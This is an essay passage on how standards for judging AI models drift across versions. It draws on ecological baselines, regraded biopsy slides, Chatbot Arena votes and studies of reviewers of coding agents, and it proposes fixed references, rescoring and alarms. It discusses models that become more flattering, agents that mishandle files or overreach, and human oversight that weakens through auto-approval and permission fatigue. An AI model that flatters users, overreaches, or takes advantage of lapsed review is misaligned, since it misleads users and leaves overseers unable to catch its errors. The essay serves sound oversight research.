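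In North America, conservationists have usually chosen the period just before European contact as their baseline. Alagona, Sandlos and Wiersma (2012) object in *Past Imperfect* that people had already been reshaping the continent for thousands of years, notably with fire. Some of the abundant wildlife that settlers described may have been unusual, because Indigenous hunting had declined in the preceding decades. A few ecologists would instead go back 13,000 years and use African and Asian animals as substitutes for mammoths and sabre-toothed cats. Alagona and colleagues consider all such targets arbitrary, since ecosystems have never stopped changing.

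In *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) warn against "nostalgic pasts" in which nature was pristine until people spoiled it. Colonisers used that picture to justify taking land from the people who had looked after it. Alleway and colleagues also note that people sometimes mistake a recovering species for an invasive or overabundant one. A team used to a flattering model could similarly mistake an honest model for a rude one.

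McNellie and colleagues object to using the past as a target mainly because people often can't measure it, test claims about it, or return to it. Restoring the Florida Everglades to their state before 1880, for example, would threaten the livelihoods of people who live there now. These objections are much weaker for AI. A developer that has kept a working copy of version 0 can measure it, check claims about it, and even put it back into service. But the developer still has to decide whether going back to version 0 is desirable, and better records aren't enough to settle that. *Beyond Baselines* (Campbell, Gray and colleagues, 2009) similarly argues that decisions about whether and how to reconstruct a past marine ecosystem involve value judgments.

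### The error each reference point invites

Treating the first version as the standard can lead to opposite mistakes. Suppose version 0 flatters the user in 30 of 100 situations, version 5 in 10 and version 10 in 20. A critic who regards version 0 as the model's true character would count the improvement by version 5 as damage. A manager who only compares the model with version 0 would approve version 10 because it flatters less, and miss that flattery has doubled since version 5.

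Comparing with the last version judged acceptable would reveal that relapse, as long as version 5 is still the reference. But if each approved version becomes the new reference, the standard can fall a little with each approval.

McNellie and colleagues propose a present-day alternative called "Best-on-Offer". Officials in New South Wales set benchmarks for native vegetation from the upper part of the range for each vegetation type, using about 36,000 survey plots. A developer could similarly compare each trait with the best result any version has achieved. This would catch the relapse, and the standard would never drop. But the best result is partly luck. If ten versions all had a true flattery rate of 10% and each score had a typical error of 3 points, the lowest score would be about 5%. An eleventh version with the same true rate would then seem about 5 points worse. Using the upper part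 of a range, as in New South Wales, reduces this problem. It doesn't help if every version so far has been poor, and McNellie and colleagues accept that a present-day reference carries a risk of shifting baselines.

People who judge models against a written standard may be tempted to ignore any change the standard permits. For example, if a specification doesn't settle cases like the resignation letter, both DeepSeek models could comply with it even though they usually did opposite things.

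The remaining candidate is what people today think after proper consideration, which can correct a mistake in both the first version and the original specification. Mitic and colleagues put their ten scenarios to 1,649 adults in the United States. Among those who answered consistently, 74% wanted the AI to write the satirical sketch as requested, but the newest models in the six families did so only 22% of the time. For the resignation letter, 64% wanted the AI to talk through the user's finances first, and the newest models always did. That matches the majority but never gives the other 36% what they wanted. Even a perfect survey would not settle whether a model should always follow the majority or vary its behaviour as much as people's preferences vary.

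These answers don't seem carefully considered. People typically spent 20 to 32 seconds on a scenario, and between 12% and 27% of them, depending on the scenario, changed their choice when they saw it again with the options reversed. A more basic problem is that the survey measures people's present judgment, which is what Pauly expected to shift. If the same survey in 2031 found that only 40% wanted the sketch as requested, it couldn't show by itself whether people had thought harder about stereotypes or had got used to cautious models.

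### Detecting a change without condemning it

The first version may have been worse than later ones, which is an objection to using it as a standard but not to using it to detect change. Detecting change only requires that version 0 stay the same and that testers measure every version in the same way. In the example above, version 5 is 20 points below version 0 on flattery and version 10 is 10 points below, so flattery rose by 10 points between them. A developer would find the same rise even if version 0 had never flattered anyone, because version 0's own score cancels out when the two later versions are compared.

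McNellie and colleagues think being unable to return to a past state is a serious problem for setting targets but an unimportant one for describing change. Alagona and colleagues reject historical baselines as targets but still want to use history to track how ecosystems change.

To detect change, the developer has to record whether each version scores above or below version 0, and by how much. A model that goes from 10 points below version 0 to 10 points above has moved 20 points, but its distance from version 0 is the same. The early model must also be capable of the behaviour in question. GPT-2 isn't a useful reference for how honestly an AI agent reports its work, because it couldn't work as an agent.

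Developers could make an alarm based on version 0 more informative by writing down, before training, which traits they mean to change and by how much. If they planned to make a model more careful with dangerous requests, they would expect it to defer less to users who want a powerful drone. If it also deferred less to users who want a satirical sketch, which the plan would not explain, someone would have to find out why and decide whether to accept the change.

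A team can accept a change without replacing the reference. In the earlier example, the model gave 10 flattering answers in 100 at the start, and the number rose by 2 with each version. A team that approves version 3 can raise the limit for acceptable flattery to 16 and keep measuring from version 0. When version 6 reaches 22, the people asked to approve it will see a rise of 6 since the last approval and 12 since the start.

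## Do judges score the same record the same way years later?

All these comparisons assume that 22 flattering answers in 100 means the same thing whenever somebody counts them. If the person counting has become more forgiving, the count can stay level while the model gets worse. Cancer researchers have measured this kind of change directly by having old biopsy slides graded again.

Pathologists give a prostate tumour a Gleason score between 2 and 10, depending on how likely they think the cancer is to spread. According to UConn Health Center's *Improvements in Prostate Cancer Survival Rates May Be Result of Classification Change* (2005), the urologist Peter Albertsen and colleagues collected the slides of 1,858 men diagnosed between 1990 and 1992. An experienced pathologist who didn't know the original scores regraded the slides in 2002–2004. The average score rose from 5.95 to 6.8, and about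 55% of the slides scored higher than before. Two other pathologists regraded samples of the slides and also gave higher scores, so the increase wasn't just due to one unusually strict pathologist.

The tissue was the same, and the official scoring system hadn't changed in the previous decade. Albertsen suggested that pathologists had become reluctant to give a biopsy a low score because they so often had to raise it after a surgeon removed the whole tumour.

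The new scores made it look as if treatment had improved, an effect Albertsen called "a false sense of therapeutic accomplishment." After adjustment for grade, the men's death rate from prostate cancer appeared to be 28% lower than the historical rate, although the same men had died.

The illusion arises because moving patients from a lower grade to a higher one can reduce the death rate in both. Take 100 men, half with a score of 6 and half with a score of 7. A stricter pathologist moves 20 of the men from 6 to 7, and 4 of those 20 later die:

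| | Deaths under the original grading | Deaths under the stricter grading |
|---|---|---|
| Score 6 | 5 of 50 (10%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Score 7 | 15 of 50 (30%) | 19 of 70 (27%) |
| All men | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The 20 men who moved were sicker than the rest of the lower group but healthier than the higher group, so both groups' death rates fell. To adjust for grade, a statistician applies both sets of death rates to the same mix of patients. For 50 men in each group, the original rates give 20 deaths and the new rates give about 15, an apparent improvement of 24% even though no one lived longer.

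An AI developer could fool itself in the same way. If its reviewers start calling more incidents serious instead of minor, the share that cause real harm can fall in both categories while the total harm stays the same.

Semsarian, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Low-risk prostate lesions*, reviewed four studies, including Albertsen's, in which pathologists regraded old slides. In all four, far more scores rose than fell. One small study is the most useful for separating a change in standards from a change of staff, because two pathologists regraded 38 of their own specimens after about ten years, without seeing their original judgments. They moved 10 to a higher category and 2 to a lower one. If upward and downward moves had been equally likely, at least 10 of the 12 would have been upward only about 2% of the time.

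Semsarian and colleagues attribute the trend partly to official changes in the criteria and partly to unannounced changes in where pathologists draw the line. The official changes they give dates for came from conferences in 2005 and 2014. Three of the four regradings took place before either conference, so they are good evidence of interpretation drift, a change over time in how judges score the same material or read the same words.

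### The same idea, scored twice

Judges can also disagree with themselves within weeks. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score seven research ideas in their own field, then another set of seven after a median of 23 days. In each set, six ideas came from an AI system and one came from a published paper by somebody else. The human idea was the same both times, but the researchers didn't know that one would be repeated.

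Their overall scores for the repeated idea, on a scale from 0 to 10, had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the rounds. Zhang and colleagues calculated that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points, nearly half the scale, before they could be confident that the change was more than ordinary inconsistency.

The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, but the rise was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). It became significant under only some ways of excluding outliers. Despite its title, the paper is better evidence that scores are unstable than that they drift steadily in one direction.

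Even so, the repeated idea changed the conclusion about the AI system. Zhang and colleagues had used the first round of scores to tune an AI evaluator to the researchers' preferences, and this evaluator then picked the AI ideas for the second round. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but 0.16 points lower once Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea.

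The corrected figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so the tuning may have helped, done nothing or made the ideas worse. Subtracting the change on a single idea adds all the inconsistency in that pair of scores to the result. Several repeated ideas per person would have given a better correction, but Zhang and colleagues used only one to keep the survey short.

The researchers' priorities seemed steadier than their scores. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity when choosing an overall score.

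### Voters who became harder to please

The best evidence of a steady trend in how people judge AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous models. They can vote for either answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were supposed to be fixed.

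For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024, and it increased in every pair.

Changes in the models don't seem to fully explain the rise. Models can change even under a dated name, as Facchini's results for GPT-4.1 show, but the share also rose for pairs of models with public weights, which nobody could quietly retrain. Harder questions don't seem to fully explain it either. The log doesn't include the prompts, but it labels their difficulty, and the rise persisted among easy English prompts and after adjustment for difficulty and subject.

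Voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month became stricter, with the share rising by 1.9 points a month. People who arrived later were stricter from their first recorded vote. This pattern resembles both forms of shifting baseline syndrome, personal and generational, although Chen and colleagues identified voters by internet address, so one "voter" may sometimes have been several people.

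Pauly worried about standards falling, but voters apparently came to expect more of AI models as the models rapidly improved. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site hardly changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%, so that figure alone would not have revealed the improvement.

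If standards follow whatever people are used to, they should also loosen when models get worse. That would be the dangerous case for value drift, but Chen and colleagues had no period of decline to study. Their voters also judged the quality of answers in general, and people may judge honesty or respect for users' choices differently.

Votes on which model was better were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend, even as "both are bad" votes on the same pairs kept rising. People's standard for an acceptable answer had changed without affecting how they chose between two answers.

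### Why the line moves

Laboratory experiments suggest one reason. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), people looked at 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Participants who saw a constant mix didn't change how they judged the colours.

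The same thing happened when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer. People playing members of an ethics board began to reject ambiguous proposals they would have approved earlier. In the dot experiments, neither warning people that blue dots would become rarer nor paying them to be consistent prevented the effect.

Levari and colleagues also ran the dot experiment in reverse. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. This version matters most when a model is getting worse. For example, an early model might give 10 blatantly flattering answers and 20 borderline ones, and a reviewer might count half of the borderline ones, for a total of 20. If a later version gives 20 blatant answers and 20 borderline ones, but the reviewer is now used to blatant flattery and counts none of the borderline ones, the total is still 20 even though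 blatant flattery has doubled.

Later work supports the effect but shows that it depends on the task. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) reproduced it when participants got no feedback. When participants were told after each dot whether they were right, the effect reversed, and they called fewer dots blue as blue became rare. Feedback may have shown them that most of their mistakes were false alarms. A person judging whether an AI answer is too flattering usually has no answer key, so the version without feedback seems the closer match.

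Expertise and a clearer standard may weaken the effect. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked medical professionals and novices to pick out abnormal blood cells. Without feedback, neither group's threshold moved much when the abnormal cells became rarer. They also reviewed earlier work and found that the original effect was robust for judgments without a clear standard, such as whether a colour is blue. But three studies of whether two photographs show the same face, a question with a right answer, had each found a different result.

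One failed replication is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2024, Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, tested 201 women on whether seeing more thin bodies made them more likely to call others overweight. It found no significant effect, but attributed this to the design it had copied from the original study, in which participants rarely saw the medium-sized bodies on which their judgment was most likely to change.

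Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) describes a leading explanation, that people judge each item by its place among the others they have seen recently. A purplish-blue dot looks bluer when nearly everything else is purple. In a 2022 experiment the paper cites, Levari made the rare category more extreme as it became rarer, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, and the effect shrank or disappeared. Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is universal, partly because other researchers have found it in judgments of women's bodies but not men's. They also note that nobody knows whether the effect lasts after the mix changes back. All these experiments were short, so they can explain how a reviewer's threshold might move in an afternoon but can't show what happens over five years.

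### Criteria that change during the grading

People may also change their criteria when they see what a model produces. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software developers grade a language model's attempts to pull names out of 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of mistakes they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had.

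Two participants, for example, began with a rule that everything the model extracted should be a proper noun, and failed any answer that broke it. After seeing that many answers included a few other words, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Their standard had moved towards the model's output within a single session. Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift.

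They don't treat it as a fault. Their participants often couldn't say what they wanted until they had seen some bad answers, and one said that "it's hard to know until you see it." *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for scoring text with AI, also assumes that people discover their criteria by working through examples.

When people revise their criteria after reading a model's output, it is hard to tell whether they understand the task better or have adjusted to that particular model. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this question about experts and ordinary users who made such revisions. Some of their earlier concerns faded when they did, perhaps because the examples they read had narrowed their attention. If so, a different model's answers might have led the same people to different criteria.

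Practice doesn't necessarily make people apply criteria more accurately. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers over two rounds became more familiar with the criteria but still confused them with one another. In the second round they paid more attention to references, yet tended to treat a long list of sources as a sign of credibility without checking whether the sources were real or relevant.

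Revising the criteria during a single project may do no harm as long as the graders regrade everything with the final version. Over several years and many models, the early scores usually stay as they were, so the developer has a series of scores under one heading, each based on a slightly different rule.

### Rescoring the old record

Keeping the same judges for the whole series doesn't solve the problem. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) proves this for people who score successive batches of an AI agent's work. If some judges have scored several batches, a statistician can correct for differences in strictness between judges. But if all the judges' standards drift together, no one can tell from the scores alone whether the standards or the agent changed.

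The way round this is to have today's judge score the old material again. Write *q* for the true quality of a set of transcripts and *m* for the number of points the judge's leniency adds. A comparison of stored scores gives:

(*q*(new) + *m*(now)) − (*q*(old) + *m*(then)) = change in quality + change in leniency

If today's judge scores both sets, the same leniency appears on both sides and cancels out:

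(*q*(new) + *m*(now)) − (*q*(old) + *m*(now)) = change in quality

Suppose a model's true quality has fallen from 80 to 74 over several years, while its judges have become 6 points more lenient:

| | Judged by the original standard | Judged by today's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Old transcripts (true quality 80) | 80 | 86 |
| New transcripts (true quality 74) | 74 | 80 |

The developer's files contain only two of these scores, the original judge's 80 for the old transcripts and today's judge's 80 for the new ones, so nothing seems to have changed. But when today's judge rescores the old transcripts, it gives them 86, which is 6 points higher than the new ones. The rescoring also shows that today's judge is 6 points more lenient than the original on the old transcripts, since the transcripts themselves are the same.

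Testing whether judges score a model's old answers the same way years later requires the transcripts. Albertsen needed the slides because the old Gleason scores alone would have been useless. Fan and colleagues kept only totals, so no new judge could score their models' answers again. A developer that has kept the old model working can generate new answers for today's judge, but a stored transcript avoids the difficulties of rerunning the model.

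Chen and colleagues tested a version of this correction on the Arena votes. For each fixed model, they estimated how much harsher voters had become each month from votes on pairs without that model. Subtracting this change cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Most of the apparent decline in each model therefore came from a change in the voters that also affected other models.

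As in a rerun, the judge should score the old and new sets together without knowing which is which. Mixing them also reduces the problem that Levari and colleagues identified, because the judge assesses both against the same recent examples. But a judge who has seen the old transcripts may remember the verdicts. One of Shankar's participants twice gave a bad grade to an answer that didn't seem bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. Using a different sample of old transcripts each year would help.

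A handful of transcripts isn't enough to detect a fall of 6 points out of 100. The scores in Zhang's study had a typical error of about 1.6 points out of 10, or 16 out of 100. If a judge with errors that large scored ten old transcripts and ten new ones, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 7 points between the averages (the square root of 16² ÷ 10 + 16² ÷ 10), which could easily hide such a fall. With 100 of each, the chance gap would be about 2.3 points. Real differences between transcripts would add more noise, though using the same questions for both sets would again reduce it.

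### When the leniency doesn't cancel

Rescoring works only if the judge is equally lenient towards old and new material. A judge who has come to like the newer models' style may give them extra credit for it. In the example, suppose today's judge adds another 6 points to anything written in the warm, confident manner of recent models. The new transcripts then get 86, the same as the rescored old ones, and the fall disappears again.

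Tastes in style change. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, studied about 125,000 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2018 and 2025. At the start of that period, papers whose abstracts were one standard deviation above average in their use of long, general-purpose words tended to score 0.142 standard deviations higher. By the end, that advantage had vanished (−0.015).

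The papers had changed too, so Zheng compared the human reviews with AI reviews of papers from all eight years. One family of models wrote the AI reviews in early 2025, under a single set of instructions. Their preference for elaborate wording hardly differed between the earliest papers and the latest (0.080 and 0.082), which suggests that the human reviewers' preference had changed. The comparison is imperfect because Zheng measured the wording of abstracts, while the models read full papers, often in revised versions. The fall in the human reviewers' preference is also smaller, about 0.05, when averaged over several early and late years.

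If today's reviewers rescored the 2018 papers, the scores would therefore shift by different amounts, because elaborately written papers would lose the advantage they had over plain ones. Recent papers contain more elaborate wording, so the rescoring would mix a change in the papers with a change in how reviewers respond to their style.

A developer can check for this by comparing old and new answers written in a similar style, or by having an editor rewrite some old answers in the new style without changing their content. If the rewritten versions score higher than the originals, the judge is rewarding style, and the difference in scores shows roughly how much.

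Leniency can also shrink a real gap without hiding it completely. In the example, the original judge took 20 points off the old transcripts for their faults and would have taken 26 off the new ones. If today's judge takes off half as much for every fault, the scores will be 90 and 87, a fall of 3 points instead of 6. In the extreme case, which Kaplan warned of, the judge no longer sees the fault and takes nothing off either set. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that highly rated ideas drifted more or less than poorly rated ones, which mildly supports treating leniency as a fixed number of points.

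### Which standard to keep

Even when rescoring works perfectly, it measures only how the model has changed, not whether the judge's new standard is better. Suppose a developer requires a score of 78 to release a model. Today's judge gives the old model 86 and the new one 80, so both pass. The original judge would have given them 80 and 74, so the new one would have failed. Rescoring reveals this conflict, and the developer can keep the original standard by raising the pass mark to 84.

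A change in standards may be an improvement. Zheng suggests that reviewers stopped rewarding elaborate prose because AI had made it easy to produce, so it was no longer much evidence of the care behind a paper. A judge who kept to the 2018 standard would be more consistent but easier to impress with polish. Arena's voters may also have been right to expect more once better answers were available.

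Doctors can compare each set of tumour grades with what later happened to the patients. Albertsen worried that the newer scores made some tumours look more dangerous than they were, and researchers can check this against deaths. AI developers have similar evidence for some judgments. For example, they can see whether code that a reviewer approved later failed. They have much less evidence about whether an answer was too flattering or showed enough respect for the user's choices, because there may be no later event that shows which judgment was correct.

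## Do people with good records still stop noticing change?

A developer could keep every transcript, preserve its old models and correct for changes in its judges, and still miss a gradual change because nobody looked for it or thought it worth mentioning. Attention drift is a change over time in what people look for or think worth mentioning in records they already have. Weather is a good test case because temperature records are long, precise and public, so anyone in the United States can check whether a week in March was warmer than the same week in the 1980s.

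### How unusual weather becomes ordinary

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues measured how remarkable people found temperatures by counting Twitter posts about the weather. They collected 2.18 billion posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and selected those with weather words. For each county and week, they compared the number of weather posts with the temperature, adjusting for the number of Twitter users, the season, and conditions such as rain and humidity.

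Moore and colleagues then looked at how a place's recent history affected the number of posts about the weather. When a winter week was 3°C colder than the same week in the 1980s, people posted more than usual if such cold was new, but the extra posts disappeared once that week had been that cold for more than five years in a row. They estimated that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with the more recent of those years counting most. The extra posts about hot, humid weeks declined even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

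People might have stopped posting about the temperatures because the temperatures no longer bothered them. To check, the researchers used two automated methods to score the emotional tone of posts that didn't mention the weather. Posts were more negative in unusually cold weeks and in unusually hot, humid ones. This was still true after five to ten years of similar weather, so the discomfort continued after people had stopped commenting on it.

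A baseline that follows a few years behind can hide a steady trend indefinitely. If temperatures rise by 0.05°C a year and people compare each year with the weather four years earlier, every year will seem 0.2°C warmer than normal. After 50 years the climate will be 2.5°C warmer than at the start, but the latest year will still seem only 0.2°C warmer than normal, just as each version in the stepwise example seemed only 2 points worse. Moore and colleagues did a similar calculation with 40 climate simulations of a century of high emissions. The warming became very large relative to 1981–2010 but stayed only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, against which 26% of years seemed cooler than expected.

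Twitter posts can't show whether people have stopped noticing, because someone may notice the heat and say nothing if everyone already knows about it. Posts also can't show that people have forgotten past weather, so they are only indirect evidence of personal amnesia. Grist's *Your weather tweets are showing your climate amnesia* quotes the geographer Peter Howe, whose survey research found that people in 89 countries could tell that temperatures were rising. The share of Americans worried about climate change also rose by 16 percentage points in the five years after 2013, to nearly 70%. People can evidently know about a trend without remarking on each instance of it.

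An organisation, however, also needs people to mention what they notice. If a reviewer notices that a model flatters users but no longer thinks this is worth mentioning, colleagues get no more warning than if the reviewer had never noticed.

### The same warming, shown two ways

How a record looks also affects whether people see a change in it. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, told participants about a fictional town where people skated on the lake in winter. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and others saw one showing only whether the lake had frozen each winter. Both graphs had equally strong trends.

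Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more. Their average rating was 0.40 standard deviations higher than the other group's (*d* = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). According to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, the averages for the fictional town were 7.5 and 6.6 out of 10. The gap was similar when the researchers used real data from five lakes.

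Liu and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no data create the illusion of a sudden shift. As winters warm, a lake's chance of freezing falls gradually, but the graph shows a stretch of mostly frozen winters followed by a stretch of mostly unfrozen ones. In a follow-up experiment, 73% of people who saw the lake data thought the pattern changed at a particular point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. *Informing the Boiling Frog* acknowledges that emotional connection and reduced mental effort could also contribute. Losing a skating season may mean more to people than a rise of a degree or two.

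A graph can make change easier to notice and still mislead, as it did when these participants saw a break where the trend was gradual. *Know Your Stripes?* describes a similar problem with climate stripes, which show each year's temperature as a coloured bar. The stripes didn't improve people's knowledge of how much the world had warmed. Participants already overestimated the warming, and those seeing stripes for the first time overestimated it more. The researchers think this effect may be temporary. If so, people who often see even a striking display could become less alarmed by it.

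An AI developer could apply Liu and colleagues' finding by showing reviewers individual cases as well as a score. A rise in flattery from 28 to 30 is easier to overlook than a list of business plans that version 0 criticised and version 10 praised. But a display that shows only whether a model is above or below a limit can mislead. With a limit of 20 flattering answers, a rise from 10 to 19 would look like no change, and a rise from 19 to 21 would look like a large one. Reviewers also need the score and the total change since version 0.

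People who approve AI agents' actions have a similar problem with what they see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed the user a command but didn't make its effects clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

### How human review changes with experience

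The best measurements of human oversight come from studies of software developers who use coding agents, which write code and run commands. These developers approve single actions or pieces of code rather than compare versions of a model, but the studies show how people's checking changes as they get used to an AI system.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects in the first seven months of 2025. Both found that people let more through as they gained experience:

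| Measure | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted Claude | 5% | About 9% |
| Reviews that approved an agent's code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Comments per review of an agent's code | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee Claude, but now do it by letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, though not every interruption is a check. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, while in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who kept using Claude Code for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

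Yu, Jia and colleagues compared the same reviewers over time, which avoids that problem. They also found that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during those months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. They consider habituation more likely than justified trust because they think reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting just as closely. But they measured how much reviewers commented, not how closely they inspected. An equally careful reviewer might leave 22% fewer comments if agents made 22% fewer mistakes, and the researchers didn't directly measure whether the code had improved.

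A second analysis of the same reviews, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), strengthens that doubt. It found no steady decline in how varied, technical or constructive individual comments were. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but these seemed about as informative as before.

### Justified trust and lapsed attention

Checking less can be sensible. Suppose a check takes one minute and a harmful action takes ten hours to repair. If one action in 100 is harmful, a perfect check saves an average of six minutes of repair time, so it is worth doing. If one in 10,000 is harmful, it saves less than four seconds, and a developer who still checked every action would be wasting time.

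It is hard to know how rare harmful actions are. If 300 actions in a row are harmless, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such actions are harmful (3 ÷ 300). But that assumes the reviewer would have spotted a harmful one. A reviewer who catches only 14% of harmful actions could approve 300 actions without seeing a problem even if the true rate were about 7% (1% ÷ 0.14), unless the damage was discovered some other way. Inattentive reviewers therefore see few problems, and may take that as a reason to trust the agent more.

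A good record is also evidence mainly about the version it was measured on, so someone who stopped checking because version 3 was reliable has much less evidence that version 10 is reliable.

A high approval rate can reflect justified trust or lapsed attention, and planting a known problem can show which. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one approval prompt altered to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

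Fatigue may explain the fall, but most testers missed the command even when they were fresh. They were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default. Its usage data suggest that users don't approve everything without thought, since they approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

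In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. The agent's code passed the supplied checks, but participants knew these covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

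A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Participants' success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Practice could account for some of that gain, but it at least suggests that people can become vigilant again when they learn what they missed.

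Knowing about the risks in general may not be enough to make people review more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but people who rely heavily on agents may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

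### Comparisons on a schedule

Since people may stop noticing a change or stop mentioning it, a developer can schedule comparisons rather than wait for someone to become suspicious. It could compare every new version with version 0 before release, and repeat the comparison every few months to catch changes in how it serves an existing model. A yearly comparison would be too slow for a company that releases a model every two months, because six versions would come out between checks.

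A schedule ensures that a comparison happens, but not that anyone thinks about the result. If 20 reports in a row show nothing alarming, people may stop reading them, much as users of Claude Code click through prompts. The same set of tests will also keep missing whatever it wasn't designed to find. So for part of each review, someone could read a random sample of old and new transcripts side by side and write down any differences they see.

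The developer could check its own staff for attention drift, as researchers did when they questioned villagers in Yorkshire about birds. It would ask employees how often version 0 flattered users or refused harmless requests, then compare their answers with the records. If people who had worked on version 0 now believed it behaved like the current version, the developer would need the schedule to detect changes that they could no longer detect from memory.

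### Thresholds and what happens after an alarm

A threshold tied to a fixed reference also sets in advance how much change requires attention. It works badly when it triggers alarms too often. A developer that tracks 100 traits, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm per version (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, if the errors are independent). Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms but allows more real drift before anyone responds.

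*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the problem with too many alarms by comparing two systems that refer risky actions to a person. One refers five actions a day and the other 500. The second may not be safer, because a tired reviewer may approve a dangerous action among hundreds of harmless ones. The researchers base this argument on modelling, not an experiment on people. Real users do switch their alarms off, though. In 80 of the 290 reports of mishandled files, users had let the agent act without asking, which the researchers attribute to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise have faced.

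Users can also turn off a warning after seeing it once. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. An overlapping 43% had created rules such as one allowing any Python program, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. By approving one harmless command, users also gave permission for many later ones that nobody had seen.

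Even rules that people think about beforehand can be too loose. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares people who wrote permission rules in advance with people who approved actions case by case. Among the first 94 participants analysed, those with advance rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach (confidence interval 10 to 40), but there were only 16 people in that group.

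A team responsible for a model's behaviour can weaken its alarm threshold by raising it whenever they approve a version that exceeds it. Keeping version 0 as the reference makes the total rise visible, but the team can still approve one more increase each time.

A second limit, on the total rise, could help if the team had no power to change it. In the flattery example, suppose the count may never rise more than 15 points above version 0's count of 10 without approval from people outside the team. Those people would have to decide on version 8, which gives 26 flattering answers, however many smaller rises the team had accepted. They could still raise this limit too, or dispute what counts as crossing it, as people did with Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research. The limit would also apply to changes the developer wanted, so the people who control it need to be able to grant exceptions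 and explain them in writing.

### Someone who has to respond

An alarm needs someone to act on it. A developer can name a person who must answer each alarm by a deadline and who can hold back a release until then. Otherwise, everyone who receives the alarm may assume somebody else is dealing with it.

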